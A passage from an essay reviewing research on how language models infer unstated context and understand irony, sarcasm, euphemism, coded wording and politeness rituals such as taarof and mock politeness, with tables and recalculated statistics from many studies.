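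These gains probably overstate the effect of leaving things out. The rewritten question identifies the game as well as making the user's intention clear, which helps a model that couldn't recognise the game from the picture. Smaller models recognise less, so they would gain more from this even if they understood the user's intention perfectly. Still, people on those websites managed without the missing information, and GPT-5 with web search did slightly worse on the original questions than it did without search on the rewritten ones.

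Users also seem to be leaving more out. According to *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), 62.9% of the task prompts in a 2023 sample named the action the user wanted, compared with 48.0% in 2025. Part of the drop comes from follow-up messages such as "Continue", where the action is obvious, but the share also fell among first messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

The table puts the results side by side, in percent.

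| Test | Least stated | In between | Most stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike words, English (Qwen3-ASR-1.7B) | 44.0 | 73.7 | 90.8 |
| Sound-alike words, Mandarin (Qwen3-ASR-1.7B) | 45.4 | 71.8 | 83.2 |
| Indirect requests, English (eight models) | 45 | 85 | 80 |
| Indirect requests, Korean (eight models) | 50 | 58 | 77 |
| Photo questions (GPT-5) | 48.0 | – | 57.6 |
| Photo questions (GPT-5 Nano) | 21.2 | – | 43.0 |

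Models generally do better when people state more, and small models depend on it most. I would not read much into the shapes of the curves, since "in between" means something different in each test. Leaving something unstated does not lower performance by a fixed amount. In English, the models did no worse on "I wish we had some fresh air" than on a conventional request, because the cue was strong enough.

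### Inferring the context and using it

A model may answer wrongly in these tests because it failed to infer the unstated fact, or because it inferred the fact but didn't use it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) presents CAPRI, a dataset designed to distinguish these two causes.

CAPRI consists of short conversations between a user and a chatbot about a picture, which end with a question such as "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" The thermometer shows both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the right choice depends on where the user comes from. There are ten countries and five kinds of measurement: temperature, distance, speed, size and price. The cues to the country are details like a French phone number or the name of a French shop, and they come in six levels:

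1. the question alone
2. a conversation without cues
3. a conversation that stops after one cue
4. a conversation that stops after two cues
5. the full conversation with both cues
6. a conversation without such cues in which the user says "I am from France"

At each level the researchers gave the models two separate tasks. One was to name the user's country, and the other was to answer the user's question, with the answer scored only on its unit. They tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

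With no cues, the models almost never named the right country. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80%, and two made it nearly perfect. They chose the right unit 30% to 60% of the time with no cues, and this rose much more slowly, so it still lagged when the models were nearly certain of the country. When the user stated the country, the gap narrowed for every family except Llama, whose model seemed not to connect countries with their units at all.

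Miao and colleagues link the two tasks with a formula. If $X$ is the conversation, $B$ the user's country and $y$ the answer, then

$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_B P(y \mid X, B)\,P(B \mid X).$$

$P(B \mid X)$ is how likely the model thinks each country is, and $P(y \mid X, B)$ is how likely it is to give a certain answer to a user from that country. Suppose that after one cue a model gives France a probability of 0.8 and the United States 0.2. If it always uses the right unit for the country it has in mind, it will answer in Celsius with probability

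$$1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.8.$$

After a second cue France might have 0.98, and the probability of Celsius rises to 0.98 as well. For such a model, the two curves would be the same. Now take a model that answers in Celsius 60% of the time whatever the country. It gets

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.6,$$

and still 0.6 after the second cue. Its inference has improved, and its answers haven't.

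Real models are somewhere between these two. If a model is 98% sure of France and answers in Celsius 70% of the time, it can use Celsius for users it takes to be French at most $0.70/0.98 \approx 71\%$ of the time. More cues could hardly help it, because they act on $P(B \mid X)$, which is already close to 1. The remaining errors come from the other factor, how often the model uses what it has inferred. Extra context can therefore repair a failure to infer, but it does little for a failure to use the inference.

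The slopes of the two curves should be compared with care, because the right unit can often be chosen without knowing where the user is from. Nine of the ten countries use Celsius, and most also use kilometres and square metres. A rule that always gave metric units, and dollars for prices, would be right in 2,730 of the 3,672 conversations (74%). The unit curve therefore had less room to rise than the country curve. The gap that remains at two cues, where the country was inferred almost perfectly, is better evidence. People mostly closed that gap. Given the full conversations, people who had lived in the relevant countries chose the right unit 91% of the time, although the researchers had first removed annotators whose answers were mostly wrong.

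The models' defaults show the same lack of connection. With no cues, Qwen3-VL-32B named the United States as the user's country 94% of the time, but the models mostly answered in metric rather than US customary units. Prices were the exception, since the models mostly gave them in dollars.

CAPRI doesn't show whether the models made the inference when they were answering the user's question. They could name the country when the researchers asked for it, but that request may have prompted them to work it out. While answering, they may have failed to make the inference, or made it and not used it. Miao and colleagues found that telling the models to identify the user's background before answering closed most of the gap, which fits either explanation.

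Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, examined the internal activations of six small open models. Each model received the same final message from someone who had made something, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier sentence showed whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to tell the two wishes apart just before the model replied. The probe was perfectly accurate for all six models, even on phrasings it had not seen in training, where a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. When the wish was only implied, for example because the item was a birthday present for the sender's mother or a piece for a portfolio, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the classifier given only the words.

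So the activations contained information about the sender's wish before anyone asked about it. Three of the models still gave unwanted feedback to more than a third of the people who wanted appreciation, while the other three did so in 7% to 18% of cases. A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Kwon also changed the activations along a direction related to the wish. In the smallest Qwen model, this raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%, which suggests that the model could use the information but normally didn't use it enough.

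The gap can be even larger in theory of mind. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character knew or believed in 99.4% of cases but predicted the character's behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. For example, a model might recognise that Jill believes her toy is in the drawer but still expect her to look in the cupboard. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model was systematically wrong. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%. But questions about behaviour may be harder than questions about beliefs, and the gap was much smaller on another of the study's tests and reversed for one model on a third. Similarly, Sieker and Zarrieß, in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), found that many models were much better at judging whether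 a remark was appropriate than at producing an appropriate one.

Most of this evidence that models fail to use correct inferences comes from small models, and larger ones had smaller gaps in CAPRI when they reasoned in the way the researchers prescribed. There is also evidence that stronger models from 2026 sometimes fail to make the correct inference at all. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) compares models' guesses about what users were thinking with what the users actually thought. GPT-5.4 took a user's remark about having no microwave as dissatisfaction with the previous reply, which the user had in fact appreciated. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and took a user's frustration for approval. The models were guessing the users' feelings directly, so a failure to use a correct inference can't explain these errors. The paper presents them as examples of failure, so they don't show how common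 such errors are.

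## Irony: noticing a mismatch and knowing that it is shared

Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, gave people and language models a story about two opera singers, Amy and Cathy. They often go off key, and people in the audience whisper and chuckle. After the show, Amy tells Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance."

To hear this as irony, Cathy has to notice that the words clash with the facts, realise that Amy knows they do, and realise that Amy expects her to know it too. If any of these is missing, Amy is doing something else:

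| What Amy is doing | Her words clash with the facts | She knows it | She expects her listener to know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere praise | no | no | no |
| Honest mistake | yes | no | no |
| Lie | yes | yes | no |
| Irony | yes | yes | yes |

A listener who only checks for a clash can't tell irony from a lie or an honest mistake. Working out what Amy believes rules out a mistake but not a lie, because a liar also knows her words are false. A liar hopes her listener won't notice the clash, while an ironic speaker needs the listener to notice it. Telling them apart takes second-order theory of mind, the ability to work out what one person thinks another believes.

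### Echo and pretense

On Grice's account, an ironic speaker means roughly the opposite of what she says. This doesn't explain why anyone would talk that way, since Amy could simply have said that they sang badly. Two later theories try to explain it.

According to Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's echoic theory, an ironic speaker repeats a thought that she attributes to someone else, or to people in general, and distances herself from it. Amy is echoing what the singers had hoped to be able to say. Nobody needs to have spoken the words before. Words such as "really" and "indeed" can mark an echo, according to *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (2022). The theory helps to explain why ironic praise comes much more easily than ironic blame. People nearly always hope that a show will go well, so ironic praise after a bad show can echo that hope. "What a dreadful performance" after a triumph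 works as irony only if somebody had predicted a bad one.

According to Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig's pretense theory, Amy pretends to be a naive spectator who would say such a thing sincerely, and relies on Cathy to recognize the pretense. Cathy can do that only if both of them know how the evening went.

The echo and pretense theories of irony overlap, since an actor also speaks someone else's thoughts, but they suggest different experiments. If irony is an echo, readers should recognise it more easily when a character has voiced the echoed thought earlier in the story. If irony is a pretense, it should disappear when the listener cannot know that the speaker is pretending.

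### Ten stories in fourteen versions

Guo and colleagues ran both experiments, among others. They took ten stories from earlier psychological research and wrote 14 versions of each. Amy's sentence is the same in every version, except that one puts quotation marks around "superb". The study counts 80 of the 140 items as ironic, which implies the answers in the last column.

| Version | The opera story | Ironic? |
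|---|---|---|
| Contrast 0 | excellent performance, long applause | no |
| Contrast 1 | no major problems, polite applause | no |
| Contrast 2 | Amy sings well, Cathy goes off key in one solo | yes |
| Contrast 3 | both often go off key, some people chuckle | yes |
| Contrast 4 | Amy's voice cracks, Cathy trips over a prop, people boo | yes |
| Quotation marks | as contrast 3, with "superb" in quotation marks | yes |
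| Line break | as contrast 3, with Amy's remark on a new line | yes |
| "However" | as contrast 3, with "however" before the bad news | yes |
| Echo | Cathy had predicted a superb performance | yes |
| Stated shared knowledge | both singers know that they sang badly | yes |
| Absent listener | Amy says it to Bob, who missed the show | no |
| Stated ignorance | Bob also knows nothing about how it went | no |
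| Lie | Amy says it to a strict director who may dismiss her | no |
| Lie with a motive | Amy also doesn't want the blame | no |

Three hundred native Chinese speakers read the stories in Chinese, 14 stories each, and answered five questions about each one on seven-point scales. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, Grok 3 and 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which they counted as two models, with and without a chain of thought. The models answered with probabilities. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

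| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| Does the speaker believe that things went well? | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Does the speaker want the listener to believe it? | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| Will the listener believe it? | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to believe it? | 76.0 | 84.1 |

The models did worse than people only on irony. They did better than people on every question about beliefs and intentions, which a reader is thought to need to understand in order to recognise irony. Calling every remark ironic would have scored 57%.

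### Sensitivity and response bias

Accuracy mixes up two things: how well a reader can tell ironic remarks from others, and how ready the reader is to answer "ironic" when unsure. Signal detection theory separates them. It starts from the hit rate $H$, the share of ironic remarks that the reader calls ironic, and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of other remarks that the reader calls ironic. Sensitivity $d'$ and response bias $c$ are then

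$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. A reader who can't tell the difference has a $d'$ of 0. A reader who leans neither way has a $c$ of 0. A reader with a negative $c$ leans towards "ironic".

People had a hit rate of 0.87 and a false-alarm rate of 0.38, which gives

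$$d' = 1.13 - (-0.31) \approx 1.4, \qquad c = -\frac{1.13 - 0.31}{2} = -0.41.$$

GPT-5 called 79 of the 80 ironic remarks ironic, but also 41 of the other 60. Its rates are 0.99 and 0.68, and so

$$d' = 2.24 - 0.48 = 1.76, \qquad c = -\frac{2.24 + 0.48}{2} = -1.36.$$

On these figures, GPT-5 distinguishes ironic from non-ironic items somewhat better than people do, but it loses accuracy because it is much more biased towards answering "ironic". With the same sensitivity but people's bias, its hit rate would be about 0.90 and its false-alarm rate 0.32, and it would get about 81% of the items right instead of 70%.

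The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence for the advantage in sensitivity. All ten models had false-alarm rates between 0.67 and 0.78, far above people's 0.38. The advantage in sensitivity is less certain because $z$ is very steep near 1. GPT-5 missed only one ironic remark, and if it had missed three, its $d'$ would have been 1.30, slightly below people's. The researchers also pooled the answers of 300 people whose bias varied, which tends to understate a typical individual's sensitivity.

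### Mild mismatches and lies

Some false alarms come from mild mismatches. When the show went smoothly and the audience clapped politely, the models gave an average probability of 0.38 that "superb" was ironic, although a singer who says this is probably just pleased. When one singer had gone off key in one solo, the average was already 0.93, and it hardly changed for worse performances. People's ratings rose gradually, from 0.09 for the excellent show to 0.85 for the disaster. The answer key counts the remark as ironic after the single bad solo, so the models gained points there for their certainty, though the case is debatable.

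Only 20 of the 60 non-ironic items are about something that went well, such as a show, a film or a fishing trip. The other 40 are lies or remarks to someone who didn't know what had happened, so they account for at least 21 of GPT-5's 41 false alarms.

The models recognized the lies. In the version where Amy doesn't want the blame, their average rating for whether she wants the director to believe her rose from 0.14 to 0.91, while people's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. But the lie changed the models' irony ratings much less than people's. It cut the odds that people called the remark ironic by a factor of about nine, and the odds that models did by a factor of 2.3. A person with a 0.8 probability of calling the remark ironic would drop to about 0.3, while a model at 0.93 would drop to 0.85. Guo and colleagues call this "intent-irony decoupling".

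They conclude that models detect a conflict between words and context but lack the second-order theory of mind needed to infer irony from it. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their own results, since the models did better than people when asked what the speaker expects the listener to believe. It looks more as if the models infer what the speaker expects but fail to use it, a problem that also appeared in the tests on units of measurement and on feedback.

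The models may also simply use the word "irony" more loosely. A singer who has just been laughed at and boasts to her director is in an ironic situation, in one everyday sense of the word, and the prompt asked for the probability of "irony or sarcasm" without defining either. People's false-alarm rate of 38% suggests that many of them read the question loosely too. The prompt also told models to keep their irony rating consistent with their other ratings wherever a speaker's words differ from her true attitude, and it's unclear how that applies to a lie. Defining irony in the prompt would test whether the false alarms go away.

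The study offers less support for the idea that models rely on superficial features of the text. Quotation marks around "superb" raised irony ratings more than any other change in form, but they did so significantly less for models than for people, because the models' ratings were already near the top of the scale. The same ceiling undermines the test of the echoic theory. Cathy's confident prediction could hardly raise the models' ratings further, so we can learn little from their weak response about whether they recognise echoes. The test of pretense theory doesn't have this problem, because a listener who missed the show should lower the ratings, which had plenty of room to fall. People's ratings fell as expected, but the models' ratings changed only slightly.

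All of this rests on ten stories in which a positive remark follows a bad outcome. Deadpan or affectionate irony might produce different errors.

### Why vignettes and real posts give opposite verdicts

Earlier tests gave mixed results on whether models understand irony at all. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 50 people on short stories that ended in an ironic or a sincere remark. GPT-4 did better than the people. GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some of the ironic ones, the opposite tendency to that of the 2025 models. LLaMA2-70B made both kinds of error.

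*SarcasmBench*, from the same year, suggested the opposite. According to *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), it tested eleven large models on six collections of texts, and smaller models trained specifically to detect sarcasm beat them, although GPT-4 did much better than the other large models. Wen and Tian (2025), in *Understanding ironic utterances*, found that ChatGPT-4o scored perfectly on situational irony, such as a fire station burning down, but had clear difficulty with verbal irony. A review of story-based tests, *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), also found that GPT-4 did worse than people on irony and sarcasm.

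These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the tests require different abilities. In a vignette, the narrator describes what happened, so the reader already has the facts needed to spot a mismatch with the speaker's words. The sincere remarks in the 2024 stories also matched the facts, so a reader could score well by checking for a mismatch, without considering what the speaker expected the listener to know. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) suggests that a mismatch in sentiment may be a sufficient cue. Models score lower on the versions with liars and absent listeners, where detecting a mismatch is not enough.

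Percentages from very small tests can also mislead. *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and the human participants recognised all the sarcastic remarks in a set of short items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised 66.7%. The set contained only three such remarks, so Gemini missed one.

Real posts rarely have a narrator to explain them. A tweet that says "Great service today" may be sincere or furious, and often readers can tell only if they know what happened. In *RAM-SD* by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o averaged a macro-F1 of 67.8 out of 100 at detecting sarcasm in four collections of forum posts, television dialogue and tweets. Macro-F1 averages how well a model identifies sarcastic texts and how well it identifies the rest. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019 that the researchers trained on each collection, averaged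 70.4. Their own system reached 77.7 by giving GPT-4o six labelled examples and dividing the analysis among several specialised prompts, so some of GPT-4o's errors came from how the researchers had prompted it.

Part of the trained models' lead may come from quirks of the datasets. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found that sarcastic posts in a corpus of online debates average 42 words and the others 56. A model trained on such posts can do slightly better just by using their length. Length can't explain the whole lead, though, because RoBERTa also beat GPT-4o on tweets, where both classes average about 14 words.

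False alarms are also a bigger problem outside the laboratory, because irony is probably rarer there than in the test collections. For example, 48% of the tweets that Haroon used are ironic. A hypothetical model that correctly classifies 80% of ironic posts and 70% of the others would be right 75% of the time if half of the posts were ironic. In a chat where only 10 in every 100 posts were ironic, it would flag 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of the posts it flagged would be ironic.

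Strachan and colleagues found a bias in LLaMA2-70B that their original test had hidden. The test uses stories about faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing the relevant fact, so the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. LLaMA2-70B beat people at recognising this. But when the researchers wrote new versions, including some which implied that the speaker did know, the model hardly distinguished these from neutral ones. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, even when there wasn't one. GPT-4, by contrast, usually answered that the original stories didn't give enough information, but when asked which answer was more likely, it was right every time.

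### Sarcasm in other languages

Most of the well-known sarcasm collections are in English, and results from elsewhere are mixed. Achi (2026), in *The Register Gap*, tested models on Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. One pair of items uses the Pidgin sentence "You don try well well", which is warm praise at a graduation and sarcasm when said to a mechanic who has returned a car still faulty for the third time. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged irony correctly in 28 of 29 items. Achi warns that the items describe the situation in more detail than a reader of real social media would have, and he wrote the items and the answers himself.

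Five models, including Llama-3-8B and the newer Gemma-4-31B, did much worse on an example from *VakyArth* (2026), a test of Indian languages. Someone arrives late, and their aunt remarks in Punjabi, "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program." All five models took this as a warm welcome. They under-read the remark, whereas the models in the opera study over-read. One possible reason is that nothing in the aunt's sentence is plainly false. The program may well be about to start, and only the title "VIP" is wrong for a relative who has kept everyone waiting. A model that looks for a conflict between the words and the facts would find an obvious one in "superb performance" but very little here.

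It is a single example, though, and it comes from a paper that presents it as a failure.

### Tone of voice

Some models now take audio directly, so they can use the speaker's intonation, but they don't seem to get much out of it. *CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with English and Chinese recordings altered to keep either the words or the melody and rhythm of the speech. Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, distinguished sarcastic from non-sarcastic clips better when it had the words. The measure was how often a sarcastic clip gets a higher score than a non-sarcastic one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1, and the result was about 0.14 higher for the words than for the melody and rhythm. This measure doesn't depend on the score at which the model starts calling a clip sarcastic, so response bias can't account for the difference.

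Adding the voice to a transcript mostly makes a model more likely to label speech as sarcastic. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, gave Qwen3-Omni clips from English-language sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, with and without sound. In English, sound added false alarms on 9.8% of all clips and removed misses on 7.5%, so the model made slightly more errors in total. In Chinese, the figures were 8.6% and 9.7%, so it made slightly fewer. In both languages, the model caught more of the real sarcasm with sound but also labelled more sincere speakers as sarcastic. The abstract's statement that audio doesn't improve the detection of real sarcasm doesn't fit the drop in misses.

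The sincere clips that the model mistook for sarcasm tended to have a higher pitch and more irregular pauses than those it judged correctly. Sarcastic English clips had a lower pitch than sincere ones, while the main signs of sarcasm in the Chinese clips were longer total pauses and a more varied melody. To test whether pitch and pauses caused the errors, Chen and colleagues took sincere clips that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. Two Qwen models then called 34% to 61% of the English clips and 19% to 41% of the Chinese ones sarcastic. The same changes misled Gemini 3 Flash Preview in only 5% to 17% of cases.

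The researchers used software to check that the altered clips were still intelligible, but they don't report asking people whether the clips now sounded sarcastic. They cite earlier experiments in which listeners heard more sarcasm after similar changes to pitch and duration, so some of the models' new answers may be what a human listener would have said.

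## Euphemism and politeness: mild words for a harsher meaning

Unlike an ironic speaker, someone who uses a euphemism usually hopes the message will get through without anyone dwelling on the words. For example, when a host tells a guest "You must be tired," the remark works best if the guest simply gets up to leave.

### Why people soften what they mean

According to *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, polite wording is usually an inefficient way to pass on information and is sometimes false, yet adults use it all the time, even in arguments. The classic explanation is face, the public image that people want to keep up. Criticism threatens the listener's face, so speakers soften it. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, give the example of saying that a friend's bad poem "wasn't terrible". Speakers also protect their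 own face, since most want to seem both kind and honest.

The other explanation is deniability. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication and deniability*, quote the remark "Handsome armour. Not a scratch on it." The speaker is suggesting that the wearer has never fought, but if the wearer objects, the speaker can say he was admiring the armour.

A listener recovers the harsher meaning by asking why the speaker avoided the plain word. "You don't look happy" usually means that you look sad, whereas "You don't look sad" tends to mean something in between. In *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, Gotzner and Scontras (2026) tested whether this asymmetry depends on who is speaking. In one experiment, participants met a speaker who tended to deny what he had implied and another who stood by it. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far a remark such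 as "the CV is not good" conveyed that the CV is bad. Their ratings were clearly higher for the speaker who stood by his implications. The same words therefore convey a stronger message from one person than from another, and a reader who knows nothing about the speaker can only assume an average speaker.

Gotzner and Scontras also conclude that deniability, not concern for the listener's face, is the key to the asymmetry. They found the asymmetry reliably with a speaker who denied things, but not with one described as protecting other people's feelings. The evidence for this is thin because the two estimates are nearly the same. In their combined analysis, the asymmetry was 0.31 for the denying speaker and 0.24 for the considerate one, each with a margin of about 0.3, and only the first was statistically significant. The largest estimate, 0.45, was for a speaker who protected his own image,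 which does suggest that listeners think about more than their own feelings.

Deniability may also protect speakers less than they hope. In one of Bonalumi and colleagues' stories, Tommy tells his girlfriend that he went to the laundry room, and she later hears that he spent the afternoon with another student. When confronted, he says he only meant that he was helping the student with the washing machine. Across four such stories and 507 readers, denials like this had no measurable effect on how much people blamed the speaker, but a motive to mislead clearly increased blame.

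### Euphemisms that a reader can learn

"Passed away" means "died" whoever says it, so a model can learn it as vocabulary. "You must be tired" is a request to leave only in particular situations, such as when a host says it to a guest late at night, so a dictionary could not list that meaning. Many phrases fall between these extremes, with both a softened and a literal use. Even native speakers may disagree about which expressions are euphemisms, according to *When Does Language Transfer Help?* (2025), so researchers use the term "potentially euphemistic terms".

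In the standard test, a model reads a sentence in which a term that can be a euphemism is marked, and decides whether the writer used it as a euphemism or literally. For example, "disabled" is a euphemism when it describes a veteran and literal when it describes a firewall (Biyik, Barak and colleagues, 2026, *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*).

Language models understand familiar euphemisms much better than unfamiliar ones. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, got nearly 100% of common euphemisms right but failed to recognise "ice" as methamphetamine. Newer models were trained on far more text, so their gaps are probably in newer expressions.

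Biyik and colleagues tested whether a model that learns euphemisms in one language can recognise them in another. They collected 70 terms in Turkish and 71 in English, and split each language's terms into two groups by whether the other language has a euphemism for the same taboo subject. Both languages have euphemisms for death, such as "pass away" and *vefat etmek*. English also has "the birds and the bees" for sex education, for which the researchers found no Turkish counterpart. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model, on one group of terms and tested it on all four. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of real euphemisms that a model finds with the share of its "euphemistic" answers that are right.

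| Trained on | English, shared | English, unshared | Turkish, shared | Turkish, unshared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, shared | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| English, unshared | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Turkish, shared | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Turkish, unshared | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Scores fell sharply when the model was tested in the language it hadn't been trained on. Training on subjects shared by both languages helped when the model went from English to Turkish, but from Turkish to English, training on unshared terms worked slightly better. After learning from Turkish, the model took "between jobs" literally, because Turkish speakers typically use direct terms for unemployment. It also made the opposite mistake with *dört kollu* ("four-armed"), a Turkish euphemism for a coffin, which it called a euphemism in a sentence about a four-armed goddess. It had apparently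 learned the phrase without learning to check the context.

The 0.85 in the top left corner may also depend heavily on vocabulary. Of the 36 shared English terms, 13 appear in the data only as euphemisms, so the model can classify those correctly just by remembering the term. None of the unshared English terms appear only as euphemisms, and the model scored only 0.62 on them. The researchers acknowledge that the same terms could also appear in both training and test sentences.

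Another high score means very little. Biyik and colleagues describe transfer from English to Turkish as robust in some subjects, with an F1 of 0.90 on unshared terms about employment. But 82% of those Turkish examples are euphemistic. A model that answered "euphemistic" every time would find all the euphemisms and be right 82% of the time, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.82 \times 1}{0.82 + 1} = 0.90.$$

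GPT-4o, given a definition of euphemism but no training, averaged 0.75, almost matching XLM-RoBERTa's average on the group it was trained on (0.77). But GPT-4o answered "euphemistic" too often in all four groups. It gave this answer for 77% of the examples with unshared Turkish terms, when only 59% were euphemistic. If the F1 scores are for the euphemistic class, it must have caught about 92% of the euphemisms there and misread about 55% of the literal uses as euphemistic. This over-reading is similar to the models' tendency to call Amy's boast ironic.

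### Ways to disguise a meaning

People replace euphemisms once everyone recognises them, and on social media they also do so to avoid moderation software, which looks for known words. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts such disguised wording into eleven classes by how a reader recovers the meaning, rather than by why the speaker hid it. It puts euphemism in a class called semantic circumlocution, together with roundabout descriptions and deliberate vagueness.

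Firoozfar and colleagues collected 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and two annotators marked every coded expression. About 45% of the posts had at least one. The researchers then asked three models to find the coded expressions, with and without a description of the eleven classes in the prompt. The table covers six of the classes and shows the percentage of posts in each that GPT-5.4 recognised as coded.

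| Disguise | Example | What the reader needs | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "w33d" for weed | the look of the word | 80 | 94 |
| Similar sound | "not see" for Nazi | the sound of the word | 65 | 76 |
| Cipher or rule | "1312" for ACAB | the rule | 59 | 95 |
| Reassigned word | "accountant" for sex worker | the group's convention | 56 | 71 |
| Metaphor or association | "snow" for cocaine | the resemblance | 73 | 93 |
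| Semantic circumlocution | "that kind of content" for pornography | the context | 65 | 76 |

The description helped most with ciphers, because a reader who knows that numbers can stand for letters knows the whole method. It helped least with circumlocution and similar sounds. A reader who knows that people use vague phrases to hide things still has to work out what "that kind of content" refers to in a particular post. These figures somewhat overstate how much the description helped, since the annotators sorted the expressions into the same classes that the prompt described.

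Without the description, GPT-5.4 found 60% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged 7% of the others, so it missed hidden meanings far more often than it saw ones that weren't there. GPT-4o did the reverse with euphemisms, probably in part because the tasks differed. Biyik and colleagues pointed to a phrase and asked whether it was a euphemism, which invites suspicion, while GPT-5.4 had to detect hidden meanings in ordinary-looking posts unprompted. Results also varied between models. On 800 Chinese reviews, about half of them coded, GPT-5.4 got 58% right without the description and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 72%.

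### Offers that the listener should refuse

At the end of a ride in Iran, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time," but the passenger should still insist on paying. This is taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people make offers, refuse them and press them again. The passenger has to recognize the ritual from the situation, because the driver is neither speaking in code nor hiding a harsher meaning. A passenger who thanks him and leaves without paying has misunderstood him.

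Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 role-play scenes to test whether models know this. In 70% of them, the situation calls for taarof. For instance, if a boss who is getting up for coffee offers some to an employee, the employee should decline at first. In the other 30%, taarof would be a mistake. When an employee has brought everyone a traditional drink from his own culture, the CEO shouldn't decline, because that could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 judged whether each reply did what Iranian custom requires, and it agreed with human judgements on 47 of 50 sampled replies.

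| Reader | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models, all from 2024 and including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, did about as well as people with no Iranian background, although each group of people had only eleven members. The models' wrong replies were usually still polite, such as telling the taxi driver "That's very kind, thank you so much!" A general politeness classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 42% of its replies followed the custom where taarof was expected.

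When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, accuracy in the scenes that call for taarof rose from 37% to 69% for DeepSeek V3 and by 33 points for GPT-4o. The English versions already specified Iran as the setting, and removing this made little difference to the larger models. These models had apparently learned a good deal about taarof but didn't apply it when the English text mentioned Iran, much as other models could name a user's country and still choose the wrong unit of measurement. Alternatively, the models may tend to include ritual phrases whenever they reply in Persian, which would raise accuracy in these scenes whether or not they had interpreted the driver correctly.

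Some suitable replies also had unsuitable reasons. In one scene, a woman offers to pay for a friend's dinner. GPT-4o, playing the friend, declined, saying it was customary for the man to pay, although nobody had told it that the friend was a man.

### Polite words with a hostile purpose

Taarof is a convention, so a newcomer can learn its general rules. Mock politeness, in which people use polite words to attack, depends much more on what particular people know about each other. Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, had models label 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. In one, a man arrives late at a barbecue restaurant, and a friend marvels that such a busy person has honoured the place with his presence, much like the Punjabi aunt's joke about the VIP. Six models, including GPT-5.1, labelled 72% to 86% of the dialogues correctly with only basic instructions.

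With 100 items, these percentages have a standard error of about 4 points, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one interview, an actor says he hopes to make a film, and when the host asks whether he would play an ugly character, he answers "Sure, sure" with a laugh. Zhang and colleagues count this as mock politeness, but he may have been willing to play the part.

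Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, present a much larger test, ZhenhuanBench. Its 1,592 items come from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about the rivalries of an emperor's consorts. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival who has just become pregnant: "Sister Fucha is truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days." Here is how a listener could get from the congratulation to the insult:

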